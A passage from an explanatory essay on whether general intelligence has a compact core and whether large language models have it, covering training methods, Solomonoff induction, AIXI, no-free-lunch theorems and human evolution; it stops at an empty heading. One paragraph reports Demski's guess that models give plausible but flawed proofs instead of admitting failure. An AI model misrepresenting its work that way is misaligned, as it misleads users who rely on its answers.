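# The "core of general intelligence" hypothesis and whether current AI systems already contain it

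## The competing positions and where they came from

The core hypothesis is that one compact algorithm or mechanism accounts for general intelligence, the capacity to learn and solve problems across many unrelated fields. The debate developed mostly among people who worry about the risks of advanced AI, because the answer bears on how suddenly machines might overtake humans. If a few ideas separate a chess program from a mind that can run a company, whoever finds them could quickly turn an unimpressive system into a very powerful one. If general ability is instead a large collection of separate skills, somebody has to build or train each one, and progress should be piecemeal.

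Most of the argument is now about whether large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). People define AGI very differently. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, doesn't count existing AI as AGI because it cannot found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Abram Demski, another safety researcher, is willing to call today's chatbots AGI in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with his colleague Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He reserves the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a machine that does almost everything better than people. Disagreements about whether AGI has arrived may therefore be only about the definition, but the dispute about the core of general intelligence is more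 substantial.

### Three questions

Arguments about the core often run three questions together:

1. Does one compact mechanism account for general intelligence at all?
2. Do current AI systems already have it?
3. If they lack something, is it one idea or many?

On the missing-core view, the core exists and current systems lack it. On the layered view, current systems already have the essential mechanism, and progress comes from adding scale, training stages, memory and tools. On the ensemble view, there is no single core, and general ability is many narrower abilities working together. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen both think that LLMs fall short, but they disagree about how many ideas are missing. Byrnes expects one fairly simple core, while Benson-Tilsen expects several algorithmic ideas. They therefore expect different futures, since a single discovery can come without warning but several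 would probably take a while.

Conflating the questions also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If an LLM succeeds at a task that everyone thought required general intelligence, the model may be more intelligent than people expected, or the task may require less intelligence than they thought. Benson-Tilsen thinks people should draw both conclusions, and complains of a "missing update" about the task. Demski roughly agrees, and admits that he had expected fluent conversation to come with more real understanding. But he also takes seriously the possibility that no update is missing. Early aeroplanes were poor aeroplanes, and LLMs may likewise gain the understanding later.

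### How developers build a large language model

An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (weights) that together turn an input text into a guess about what comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text, split into short pieces called tokens. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the token that followed a probability p, its error is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts, styles of argument, some arithmetic and a lot of computer code, because all of these help it predict the next token.

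After pretraining alone, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The later stages that shape its behaviour and reasoning are called post-training, and Demski describes the two that matter most here. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of the model's answers are better. Developers train a second model to imitate those judgements, then adjust the LLM towards answers that the second model scores highly. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made this method famous. The first "reasoning models" appeared in September 2024, along with a method now usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding exercises, and writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before each answer. Training reinforces the kind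 of reasoning that led to correct answers.

A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that answers immediately can do little computation first. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model build on its earlier output and use far more computation on a hard question than on an easy one.

Demski sets a limit for each stage. Pretraining alone can at best reach what people have produced a lot of data about. Human feedback raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is often more than they can produce, although in practice the scoring model learns human judgement imperfectly and from hurried raters. Automatic checking removes the human judge, so the method is limited instead by the range of tasks a program can grade and by how well the resulting habits of reasoning carry over to other tasks. Demski relies on "some amount of generalization"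 for this, and much of the later evidence is about how much there is.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn a task from material in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user can invent a notation, give three examples, and get a correct fourth. Because the weights don't change, the skill lasts only while the examples remain in the model's context, unless they are reloaded from outside memory. Developers add such memory, along with tools like web search and code execution.

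A core might be in the learning algorithm, the procedure that engineers wrote to change the weights in response to data, or in the learned content, if training has produced a general problem-solving procedure and stored it in the weights. In-context learning is a reason to take a learned core seriously, since no engineer wrote the procedure by which a model learns from its prompt. Benson-Tilsen is not persuaded by the simplistic argument that a big enough network must contain the right circuit somewhere. He grants that among all circuits of a given size there may well be one that thinks like a person, but argues that we should judge what current architectures and training actually produce.

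### Where the idea came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is most closely associated with the core. But *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his paper from the 2000s, described intelligence as resting on a complex set of principles, with many specialised and interdependent processes arranged in layers from program code up to deliberate thought. This is closer to an ensemble than to a single core. Yudkowsky still expected AI to improve itself very fast, so a belief in sudden jumps does not depend on a belief in one core. One commenter under a later post by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, *two year update on my personal ai timelines*, ties that expectation to the modular picture, in which the brain is an inefficient collection of evolved parts and a machine that can rewrite its own parts has a lot to gain. The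 commenter thinks this picture has aged badly.

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, largely about whether intelligence depends more on architecture or on accumulated content. Yudkowsky emphasized architecture and thought a few deep insights into how a mind should work might give one small project an overwhelming lead. Hanson thought a useful mind consists mostly of content, meaning the knowledge and special methods that many people build up slowly and trade with one another. LLMs fit neither position neatly, because their architecture is fairly simple and very uniform, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but they do little of interest until they have been trained on a large part of everything people have written, which supports Hanson's emphasis on content.

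The AI researcher Richard Ngo used the phrase "core of general intelligence" in a conversation with Yudkowsky (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021) to describe Yudkowsky's view that humans have such a core and chimpanzees do not. Ngo challenged this view by arguing that people of very modest ability also have the core, and that their brains are built much like Einstein's. If a narrow AI without the core could overtake such people at research, he argued, it would be strange for it then to stop in the small gap between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky answered that systems without much general intelligence would probably stop improving before they reached even the weakest human reasoners.

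Yudkowsky and Ngo used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a test case. Yudkowsky called its abilities "a subhumanly shallow kind of thinking", though he granted that they were some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had come close to predicting them. He remained unconvinced that a much larger model of the same design, with 3×10¹⁴ weights and 10¹³ training samples, would match a human. He and Ngo also disagreed about jumps in general. Yudkowsky argued that complicated systems usually have thresholds somewhere, as human history had with language or culture, and that people imagine smooth progress in AI only because they do not yet know the details. Ngo replied that early humans had no cleverer species to fill in for what they could not do, but humans will do this for AI, which should soften most thresholds in its impact.

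By 2022, a different attitude was taking hold. In a post that year, Cotra wrote that she did not expect AI to become suddenly deeper or more general because somebody stumbled on "a deep core of intelligence". A reader objected that the ability to automate AI research looks like such a core, since it makes so many other abilities easier to get. Cotra disagreed. She replied that coding models already automated small parts of a researcher's work and that later ones would automate larger parts, perhaps quickly, but that at no point would something "snap into place". Another reply in the thread, apparently not hers, came close to stating the layered view by distinguishing finding a new core from gradually improving the core or cores that the field already knows.

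### Compact and ensemble intelligence

The LessWrong essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* is the most careful attempt to define the alternatives. It uses Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, where optimisation means finding good solutions and a domain is a family of problems. General intelligence is "compact", or non-composite, if there are algorithms that efficiently handle the domains of the real world without being assemblies of many narrower algorithms. The efficiency requirement excludes random search, which eventually solves any finite search problem but which nobody would call intelligent. Weaker versions of the hypothesis require only that the algorithm be universal for the most important problems, or for the most common ones.

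Under the ensemble hypothesis, such algorithms do not exist, are hopelessly inefficient, or are not meaningfully universal. A general intelligence instead combines many narrow optimisers, each good for certain problems, with machinery that picks, coordinates or generates them. The practical difference is in transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task from training on another. If intelligence is compact, a system that gets better at prediction in one domain should get better in many, whereas an ensemble has to learn each new domain more or less separately, and money spent on making it smarter brings quickly diminishing returns. The essay leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, chiefly because the human brain has so much specialised machinery, but describes itself as "exploratory and unconfident".

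The first comment under the essay improves on it by distinguishing three imaginable kinds of intelligent agent. A simple agent applies a single process to every task. A universally adaptable agent needs specialised processes for particular tasks but can create them as needed. A specialised ensemble has a stock of specialised processes and can do little beyond them. The essay's author replied that they had mostly meant "ensemble" to cover the adaptable agent.

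That reply matters because many believers in a core also have the adaptable agent in mind. Byrnes thinks the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, but he does not deny that an adult's cortex is full of specialised circuits. If one compact procedure builds those circuits from experience, the core hypothesis is true even though the finished mind looks like a collection of separate tools. The strict ensemble view requires that no common mechanism builds them. The essay is still right that a better skill-building procedure lets the adaptable agent learn the next domain faster, but does not immediately make it more accurate in every domain it already knows. Transfer in learning speed and transfer in performance are therefore separate measurements.

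A system can look general because its learning algorithm is general or because its training data are broad. A general algorithm would turn almost any stream of experience into competence. But an ordinary statistical learner trained on a written record of how people solve problems in every field may also learn passable methods for every field. The two are hard to tell apart on problems the record covers, and should differ on problems it doesn't.

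Benson-Tilsen doubts that the essential algorithms can be recovered from text, and he calls this question a crux. With a few exceptions, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, mathematicians write very little about how they discover things. They publish the finished proof but not the false starts and half-ideas they dropped within seconds, so a model trained to predict text has no direct way to learn from those. This argument is fair for pretraining but weaker for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model generates its own false starts and training adjusts it based on how they turn out.

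### Who thinks something is missing

Byrnes states the boldest form of the missing-core view, which is that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that LLMs lack it, and that companies compensate with huge amounts of computing power and tedious engineering. He expects a system with this core to learn a new field, such as industrial design, by itself, as a person does, without a research project to adapt it. An economist, by contrast, expects people to do that project before AI can work in the field, and an LLM enthusiast expects other AIs to do it.

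Byrnes considers the objection that somebody would have found such a thing by now, given the money at stake. He concedes that simple ideas are rarely found so late, but gives examples such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and Judea Pearl's framework for causal inference. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize and which might have an elegant proof. These cases show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, but not that there is one to find here. He bases that claim on the human brain. Byrnes also believes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence with any amount of further training, but he does not argue for this in the essay and says everyone should find out quite soon.

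His position is unusually easy to test, at least in hindsight, because he gives numbers. He guesses that a system with the core could train from scratch to human level on something like one consumer graphics card. Getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence might then take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario built on LLMs, the same step takes millions of person-years.

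Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind needs "a bunch of algorithmic ideas" rather than a single one. Evolution found them through a very long and rich search, and humans have few of them so far. His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, gives examples of the kind of idea he means: gradient descent, probability distributions, search, and universal computation. He claims, "though not super strongly", that humanity does not yet have enough of them. Much of his case concerns the burden of proof. He argues that a computer does not implement general intelligence by default, just as a pile of steel is not a bridge by default, so anyone who thinks the ideas are all in place should be able to say why. As evidence against current systems, he says that they need far more data than people do, that they do badly on truly novel tasks, and that a human who knew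 everything an LLM knows could do much more with it. He also doubts that current systems form their own concepts.

Some better-known critics of LLMs are less specific about what is missing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, rules out reaching human-level AI by scaling up LLMs alone, and that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever has declared a return to an "age of research". Neither remark implies that intelligence has a single core. A passage that Dwarkesh Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) comes closer to that claim. Companies pay doctors and other experts to write out sample reasoning for their models. According to the passage, the need for all that effort is a sign that the models "still lack the critical core of learning".

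In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander treats the history of AI as a family tree, running from the neural networks of the 1950s through deep learning around 2010 and the transformer, the design behind LLMs, in 2017, to human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The competing positions differ on where AGI would branch off this tree, and so on how much would have to change. LeCun would keep deep learning but branch off at the transformer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander thinks that even a true change of paradigm might not slow progress much, because companies would turn to alternatives only when scaling stalled, and would then continue from the same point with all their computing power. That is plausible if the new method is also a way to use large computers. If Byrnes is right about the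 single graphics card, the new method could arrive before scaling stalls and could start from a different point.

### Who thinks current methods may be enough

Demski grants most of the failings that Benson-Tilsen lists but doubts that they are fundamental. Some may occur because the models are too small, as larger models generally learn more from the same data. Others may come from training that rewards a model for giving people what they ask for. When asked to prove a new theorem, the LLMs he had tried would produce something plausible with a basic logical error. Demski guessed that they understood valid proof well enough but had learned to satisfy the request rather than admit failure. His observation is now more outdated than his explanation. He also argues that developers have twice raised the limit on what models can do by adding a new kind of training, and he sees no reason why they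 should not do it again.

An attendee at a live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen argued against Demski's position by comparing it to whack-a-mole. Demski can suggest a fix for every shortcoming anyone names, the attendee argued, but human intelligence may depend on a great many specific things that nobody has listed. Demski answers that capability research allows unlimited retries, and that developers need not fix every shortcoming themselves if AI becomes good enough at AI research to take over the work. Benson-Tilsen thinks this misses the point, since a system can get better at task after task without getting any closer to creative science. Neither changed the other's mind much, though Demski holds his view loosely and says his expectations shift depending on whom he talked to last.

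Yudkowsky's recent position is milder than the word "core" suggests. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, argues that general intelligence is a meaningful concept, though generality comes in degrees and has no mature formal theory. Some methods are more general than others. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not even play checkers. A variant of the first algorithm to master Go, a harder game, broke records at chess and also did well at Atari video games, but it could not have fetched milk from the shop.

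Yudkowsky and Soares would judge a system's generality by how much it learns, and give little weight to how much it knows. They compare two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual trips, but Beth can get anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, or help to lay out the streets of another town. The comparison illustrates well what a core would do for a system that had one. It also shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. Until a road closed, a newcomer who had memorised a million routes would be hard to tell from one with a map.

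### What each view leads one to expect

The entries below on transfer under the ensemble view and on jumps under the missing-core view follow what supporters have written. The entries on network internals are inferences from the definitions. The missing-core and ensemble views imply similar things about today's LLMs and differ mainly over what a better system or a human brain would look like. Evidence against the layered view therefore may not support the existence of a core.

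| | Missing-core view | Layered view | Ensemble view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Patchy now; wide once a system has the core | Real already, and wider with scale and more varied training | Mostly between related tasks |
| Learning speed | Far slower than people until someone finds the core, then at least as fast | The gap narrows with larger models, better training and memory | Fast where existing skills fit, slow elsewhere |
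| Sudden jumps | One large jump if a single idea is missing, several smaller ones if many are | Mostly steady growth, with a step when developers add a new kind of training | Separate advances in separate abilities |
| Original ideas | Mainly new combinations of known ideas | More frequent and deeper as current methods improve | Common in some fields and rare in others, depending on training |
| Network internals | Many task-specific routines and no general one | General-purpose machinery that many different tasks share | Many separate routines, plus something that selects among them |

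## What mathematical theory says about a universal learner

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, who founded the field of algorithmic information theory, published a theoretical universal learner that can be described in one line of mathematics. It addresses the old philosophical question of how to predict what comes next from what has happened so far. It is the best theoretical support for the core hypothesis, because it shows that a single procedure can learn any pattern that a computer could generate. But the procedure needs unlimited computing power, and the dispute about AI is over what brains and machines can do with a limited amount.

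### Solomonoff induction

Suppose that the data are a string of 0s and 1s and the task is to predict the next one. Solomonoff treated every computer program as a hypothesis about where the string came from. His method works as follows:

1. Choose a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program.
2. Keep every program whose output starts with the data seen so far.
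3. Give each of these programs the weight 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits.
4. Add up the weights of the programs that output 0 next and of those that output 1 next. The two totals give the odds.
5. When the next bit arrives, drop the programs that got it wrong and repeat.

If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output starts with x, the probability that the bit a follows x is M(xa)/M(x).

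For example, if only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits and one of 30 bits, their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand) and 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion). The short program therefore counts about a million (2²⁰) times as much. If it outputs 1 next and the long one outputs 0, the method gives 1 a probability above 99.9999%. If the next bit is 0, the short program no longer fits the data, and the long one gets all the weight.

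*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) derives the halving for each extra bit by counting. It gives equal weight to every possible string of 30 bits. The long program is one of these strings. The short program takes up only the first 10 bits, and the other 20 can be anything, so 2²⁰ strings count as the short program, giving it about a million times the weight of the long one. A preference for simple explanations, usually known as Occam's razor, therefore follows from having no preference among strings.

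The theory also needs a measure of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A typical random thousand-digit number has no description much shorter than itself. For a source with some randomness, such as a biased coin, K is the length of the shortest program that generates its probabilities.

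### How few errors it makes

Suppose that the 10-bit program is the source of the data. It is never wrong, so it is never eliminated, and the total weight of the surviving programs never falls below 2⁻¹⁰. That total starts at 1 or less, and it falls by at least half whenever the method gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most ten times, however long the sequence is, or at most thirty times with a 30-bit source.

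Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for any source μ whose probabilities a computer can calculate. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probability of each possible symbol, summed over the symbols. Over an endless sequence, the expected total error is at most K(μ) × ln 2, or about 0.7 for each bit of the source's complexity. The total can only stay finite if the errors shrink towards zero, so the predictions must converge on the true probabilities. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter's account of the theory, therefore treats the problem of an unknown environment as solved for prediction and classification.

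The limit on the error depends on how much there is to learn. If a source contains a million bits of arbitrary facts, like the vocabulary of a language, its complexity is at least a million bits and the limit is about 700,000. No learner can guess arbitrary facts that it has not seen. This is compatible with Robin Hanson's view that a useful mind consists mostly of content. Existing knowledge also makes new things easier to learn, because a program that can use it may be much shorter. An adult who learns a new field from a few examples may have an excellent learning algorithm, or an ordinary one and a lot of relevant knowledge.

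### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score

Solomonoff's method only predicts, but Hutter extended it to an agent, AIXI, that also acts. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, and weights each one by its simplicity and how well it fits the history so far. It then works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

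Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this ideal into a measure of intelligence. They define the score of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect there. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, and simple environments count for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Deep Blue scores very low, because it plays only chess, a single and fairly complex environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial agent that keeps a table of which actions have followed which observations and how much reward they brought. They do not know where people would come. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and they suggest that some machine learning algorithms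 might not be far behind us on this measure.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two well-known problems with the score. One is that the score depends almost entirely on simple environments. Nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet by the paper's account an agent's results in them hardly affect its score. An agent could therefore score very well by mastering elementary patterns and still be hopeless at running a company.

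The other is that complexity depends on the choice of universal machine. For any string, however intricate, somebody could design a machine on which a one-bit program prints it. Hutter usually answers by requiring a natural machine, one with no such bias built in, but nobody has a rigorous definition of natural. A string's complexity on any two universal machines differs by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. But if that program is 1,000 bits long, the weight of a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, which seems reasonable but has not been proved. This is a difficulty for the core hypothesis because a designer can make a learner's description very short by putting a great deal of knowledge into the machine that runs it.

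Legg and Hutter also deliberately leave the amount of computation out of their definition. They argue that a rat able to learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. That is fair as a point about the word "intelligence", but the core hypothesis is about efficient methods. If the amount of computation doesn't matter, compact general intelligence trivially exists, because Solomonoff's 1964 method qualifies.

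### What it would cost to run

No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly. The method depends on which programs will eventually output the data, and there is no general way to tell a program that is still working from one that will run forever without producing anything. At best, a computer can run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight when its output matches the data. The total rises towards the right value, but nobody can know how close it is.

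*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) treats incomputability as a requirement for the guarantee. For any predictor that a computer can run, a short program can build a sequence by choosing, at every step, the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. This sequence is computable, yet the predictor does badly on it forever. Solomonoff's method has a finite error on every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. Neither a brain nor an AI system can therefore be universal in his sense. If there is a core of general intelligence, it must cover a narrower range than everything computable.

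Limiting time and program length makes AIXI computable, but still far from practical. Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for up to t steps per decision. There are about 2^l such programs, so a decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. For programs of 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, 2^l is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

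A better search method would help in many cases, but probably not all. Even classical planning, in which the agent knows all the rules, can be intractable in the worst case. A practical learner has to exploit structure in the problems it meets, and will fail on problems without it. Solomonoff's theorem is compatible with both the core and ensemble views. Believers in a core expect the useful structure to be much the same in physics, commerce and conversation, so that one method can exploit all of it, while supporters of the ensemble view expect each field to need its own methods.

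### The no-free-lunch theorems

Opponents of a core cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning or search method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known of these results in 1997. For example, suppose a learner sees the first three bits of a four-bit string and must guess the fourth, and all sixteen possible strings are equally likely. For every beginning, one string continues with 0 and one with 1, so every rule, including Occam's razor, is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing at random.

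*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) concludes from these theorems that a truly general AI is not feasible. The usual reply is that the real world is not a uniform draw from all possible problems. Almost no string drawn uniformly has a pattern worth finding, since fewer than one in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Evolution and science would not work in such a world either. Solomonoff's weighting instead assumes that simpler sources are more likely, and under that assumption some learners are far better than others.

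This reply defeats the theorems as an argument against a core, but it also implies that a core must contain some assumptions about the world, because every successful learner makes them. The core can be small if it's enough to assume that the world is fairly simple, but the learner will start to look like an ensemble if it needs separate assumptions about space, other minds and language.

Goldfeder and colleagues also offer a looser version, in which a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that the energy needed to learn several tasks is the sum of the energy needed to learn each one separately. They grant that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Only experiments can show how much structure real tasks share.

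### Trained networks as approximate universal learners

The theory connects more directly to LLMs. When a network trains on sequences from many sources, some more common than others, the predictor with the lowest average error is a weighted mixture of all the sources. It shifts its weights towards the sources that best fit the text so far. This is Solomonoff's method, except that each source's initial weight depends on its frequency in the training data instead of its simplicity. The theory also gives a plausible explanation of in-context learning, which is that the network's computation on the prompt amounts to working out which source the text came from.

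Real networks only approximate this ideal, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds the additional error that results. Let η be the number of bits by which a network's average loss exceeds the lowest possible. If the training mixture weights sources by simplicity, the additional error on a source of complexity K can be as large as η × 2^K, up to a constant factor. The average over all sources, weighted by their training proportions, is at most about 0.7η. If η is a thousandth of a bit, the average additional error is negligible, but the additional error might be about 1 on a 10-bit source and about a million on a 30-bit source.

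Li and Teng produce such a large gap by altering a perfect predictor in one place. After an opening that almost never occurs in training, the altered predictor gives 0 and 1 equal odds for a long stretch. The average loss barely changes because the opening is so rare, but a source that always begins with that opening gets useless predictions throughout the stretch. Li and Teng think this helps explain how a model can have excellent benchmark averages and still fail badly on unusual tasks.

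Li and Teng show that a low average loss doesn't guarantee a low error on rare tasks, though they leave open whether gradient descent produces predictors like the spoiled one. Their result offers a reason other than a missing core why a system with a general learning method might still perform unevenly across tasks. It also supports the AI companies' remedy of adding expert-written examples. If a family of tasks makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the limit on the extra error for that family grows with η/λ, so raising its share from a millionth to a hundredth shrinks that term by a factor of ten thousand. On their account, any approximate learner would benefit from such examples, with or without a core, so the companies' reliance on them is weaker evidence of a missing core than the passage quoted by Dwarkesh Patel suggests.

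This gives the layered view some support, because it offers a theoretical reason to think that prediction can lead to general learning. But the guarantee applies only to a network that has come very close to the ideal, and nobody knows how close it must come or what that would take. Pretraining could be another method that works in principle but is far too inefficient in practice.

### Whether generality is a yes-or-no property

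The AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis raises this possibility in a 2023 post, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. Ruthenis holds that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, with nothing in between, and that LLMs don't have it. His main analogy is Turing completeness, the property of being able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of it is permanently limited, while all systems that have it can simulate one another.

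Ruthenis argues that people can form a concept of any mathematical object, and can group many objects into a new one with its own rules, as when a mass of traders becomes a market. An agent in a world much bigger than its mind must do this, because it can only store a summary of the world and cannot know in advance what kinds of summary it will need. He concludes that any generally capable agent must be able to learn any new concept and immediately use it in planning. He calls the algorithm that does this general intelligence. It may start out weak, with little computing power and little influence over the rest of the system, so acquiring it need not make a system powerful right away.

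Ruthenis argues that LLMs work differently. An LLM told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj will answer 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that variable. He suggests that it has a ready-made template for arithmetic with a slot for the variable's name, and that more abstract templates account for everything else it does. On this view, LLMs have a vast number of templates but cannot make new ones. He admits that it would be very hard to tell such a system from a weak general intelligence by its behaviour, which seriously weakens his claim that the two differ sharply.

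The first commenter under the post criticizes the analogy between general intelligence and Turing completeness. The threshold for Turing completeness is extremely low, and there is no higher threshold after it. Even Rule 110 crosses it, though it is only a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The commenter asks what we should expect to see if general intelligence also had a single low threshold and the simple recurrent neural networks of about 1995 had already crossed it. In that case, all the progress since then would have come from something other than generality.

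In the discussion on LessWrong, Ruthenis answers that general intelligence is a planning algorithm that needs Turing completeness but goes beyond it. He gives the example of someone who hears the rules of a new game and works out decent tactics before playing. The commenter replies that general-purpose computers passed the threshold decades ago and that people have since combined them with planning in many ways. AIXI already plans over every possible model of the world, and as far as the commenter knows, practical approximations to it have brought no great leap in quality. The commenter attributes the gains to accumulated content.

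The commenter has the stronger argument. Turing completeness concerns what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory, and by that standard Rule 110 can compute anything a supercomputer can. The important differences between a person, a chimpanzee and an LLM are in speed, memory and knowledge, which are all matters of degree. The ability to plan with a new concept before any practice is a more promising candidate for a core, but nothing in the mathematics makes it all-or-nothing.

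Intelligence could still change sharply even if it isn't a yes-or-no property. Another commenter compares it to the sum a + ar + ar² + …, which is 2a when r is 0.5, 10a when r is 0.9, and infinite when r reaches 1. Steady improvement in r would look unremarkable for a long time and then suddenly dramatic. This would produce the jump Ruthenis expects without a new mechanism appearing at that moment.

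### Whether human generality is an illusion

All these arguments assume that people are general. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, deny it. They argue that evolution made humans good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general only because we cannot see what we are missing. Their favourite example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. An ordinary computer can now beat him easily with a program that is not especially hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

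Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field replace AGI as its goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills, which is close to how François Chollet, the AI researcher behind a well-known series of puzzle tests, defines intelligence. They do not say how to decide which tasks are useful. They favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of the world. They also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and would not want the same AI to predict how proteins fold and do the laundry.

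Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to the claim about humans in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis distinguishes general intelligence from universal intelligence. He in effect grants that no finite system does well at everything, but argues that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data, and that brains are "extremely general" in that sense. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

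Hassabis's defence has the same weakness as Ruthenis's analogy, since Rule 110 is also general in the Turing sense. The reply to Hassabis is no stronger. Nearly all possible problems are noise that no learner could master, so the tiny fraction that people can learn reveals very little about them. A better test would be how well people learn problems that have structure but that evolution never prepared them for. Chess counts in favour of human generality on this test, because people did not evolve to play it, yet they invented it, became very good at it, and then wrote the programs that beat Carlsen.

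The definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence does not exclude a core. A single learner that could master protein folding one week and laundry the next would satisfy it, and would also be close to what Steven Byrnes means by a system with the core. Goldfeder and colleagues dispute that any single system could adapt so widely, but they offer no theorem for this and appeal instead to the human brain, which they describe as "a system of systems".

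## Evidence from brains and human evolution

Steven Byrnes treats the human brain as proof that a compact algorithm for general intelligence exists. The biological case for a core has three parts. Humans and chimpanzees are closely related, but humans can learn far more. The genome is much too small to specify the brain's connections, so it must contain something more like instructions for building a system that learns. And the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which handles most perception, speech and planning, looks fairly uniform and can sometimes take on new functions.

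### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago, and the human brain is now roughly three times the size of a great ape's. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that not much evolution happened in that time. Yet humans, with a single brain design, invented farming, science and rockets, none of which is obviously connected to life on the African savannah. If there was no time for a separate faculty to evolve for each of these, a fairly simple change to a general learner looks like a good explanation.

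An appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen's online textbook, estimates how large the genetic change was. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, and each carries two bits because it is one of four possibilities. Nielsen puts the difference from chimpanzees at 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits, and guesses that half of it concerns the brain. That half, 125 million bits, is as much information as 25 million words of English, or about 30 King James Bibles.

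Nielsen's figure is now too low. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie et al., 2025) reports that only about 1.5% of the letters differ where the human and chimpanzee sequences line up, but at least an eighth of the genome does not line up one to one. At two bits per base pair, an eighth of 3 billion base pairs is 750 million bits, or about 94 megabytes, which is three times his total. Much of this is repetitive DNA, which can be described briefly, so the useful information is probably far smaller. The 94-megabyte limit is large enough for either one elegant change to the learning algorithm or thousands of unrelated adjustments.

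In his written reply to Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo uses the same closeness to argue against a new algorithm. He says that human and chimpanzee brains are too similar, and diverged too recently, for a major change in how they think. He prefers to explain human success by three smaller differences. People have bigger brains, they grow up in a rich culture, and they have minor adaptations of motivation and attention, such as infants' interest in speech and mimicry, that make them good at learning from others. The genetic evidence fits this account as well as it fits Byrnes's, so the choice between them depends on what apes and people can do.

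### The cultural explanation

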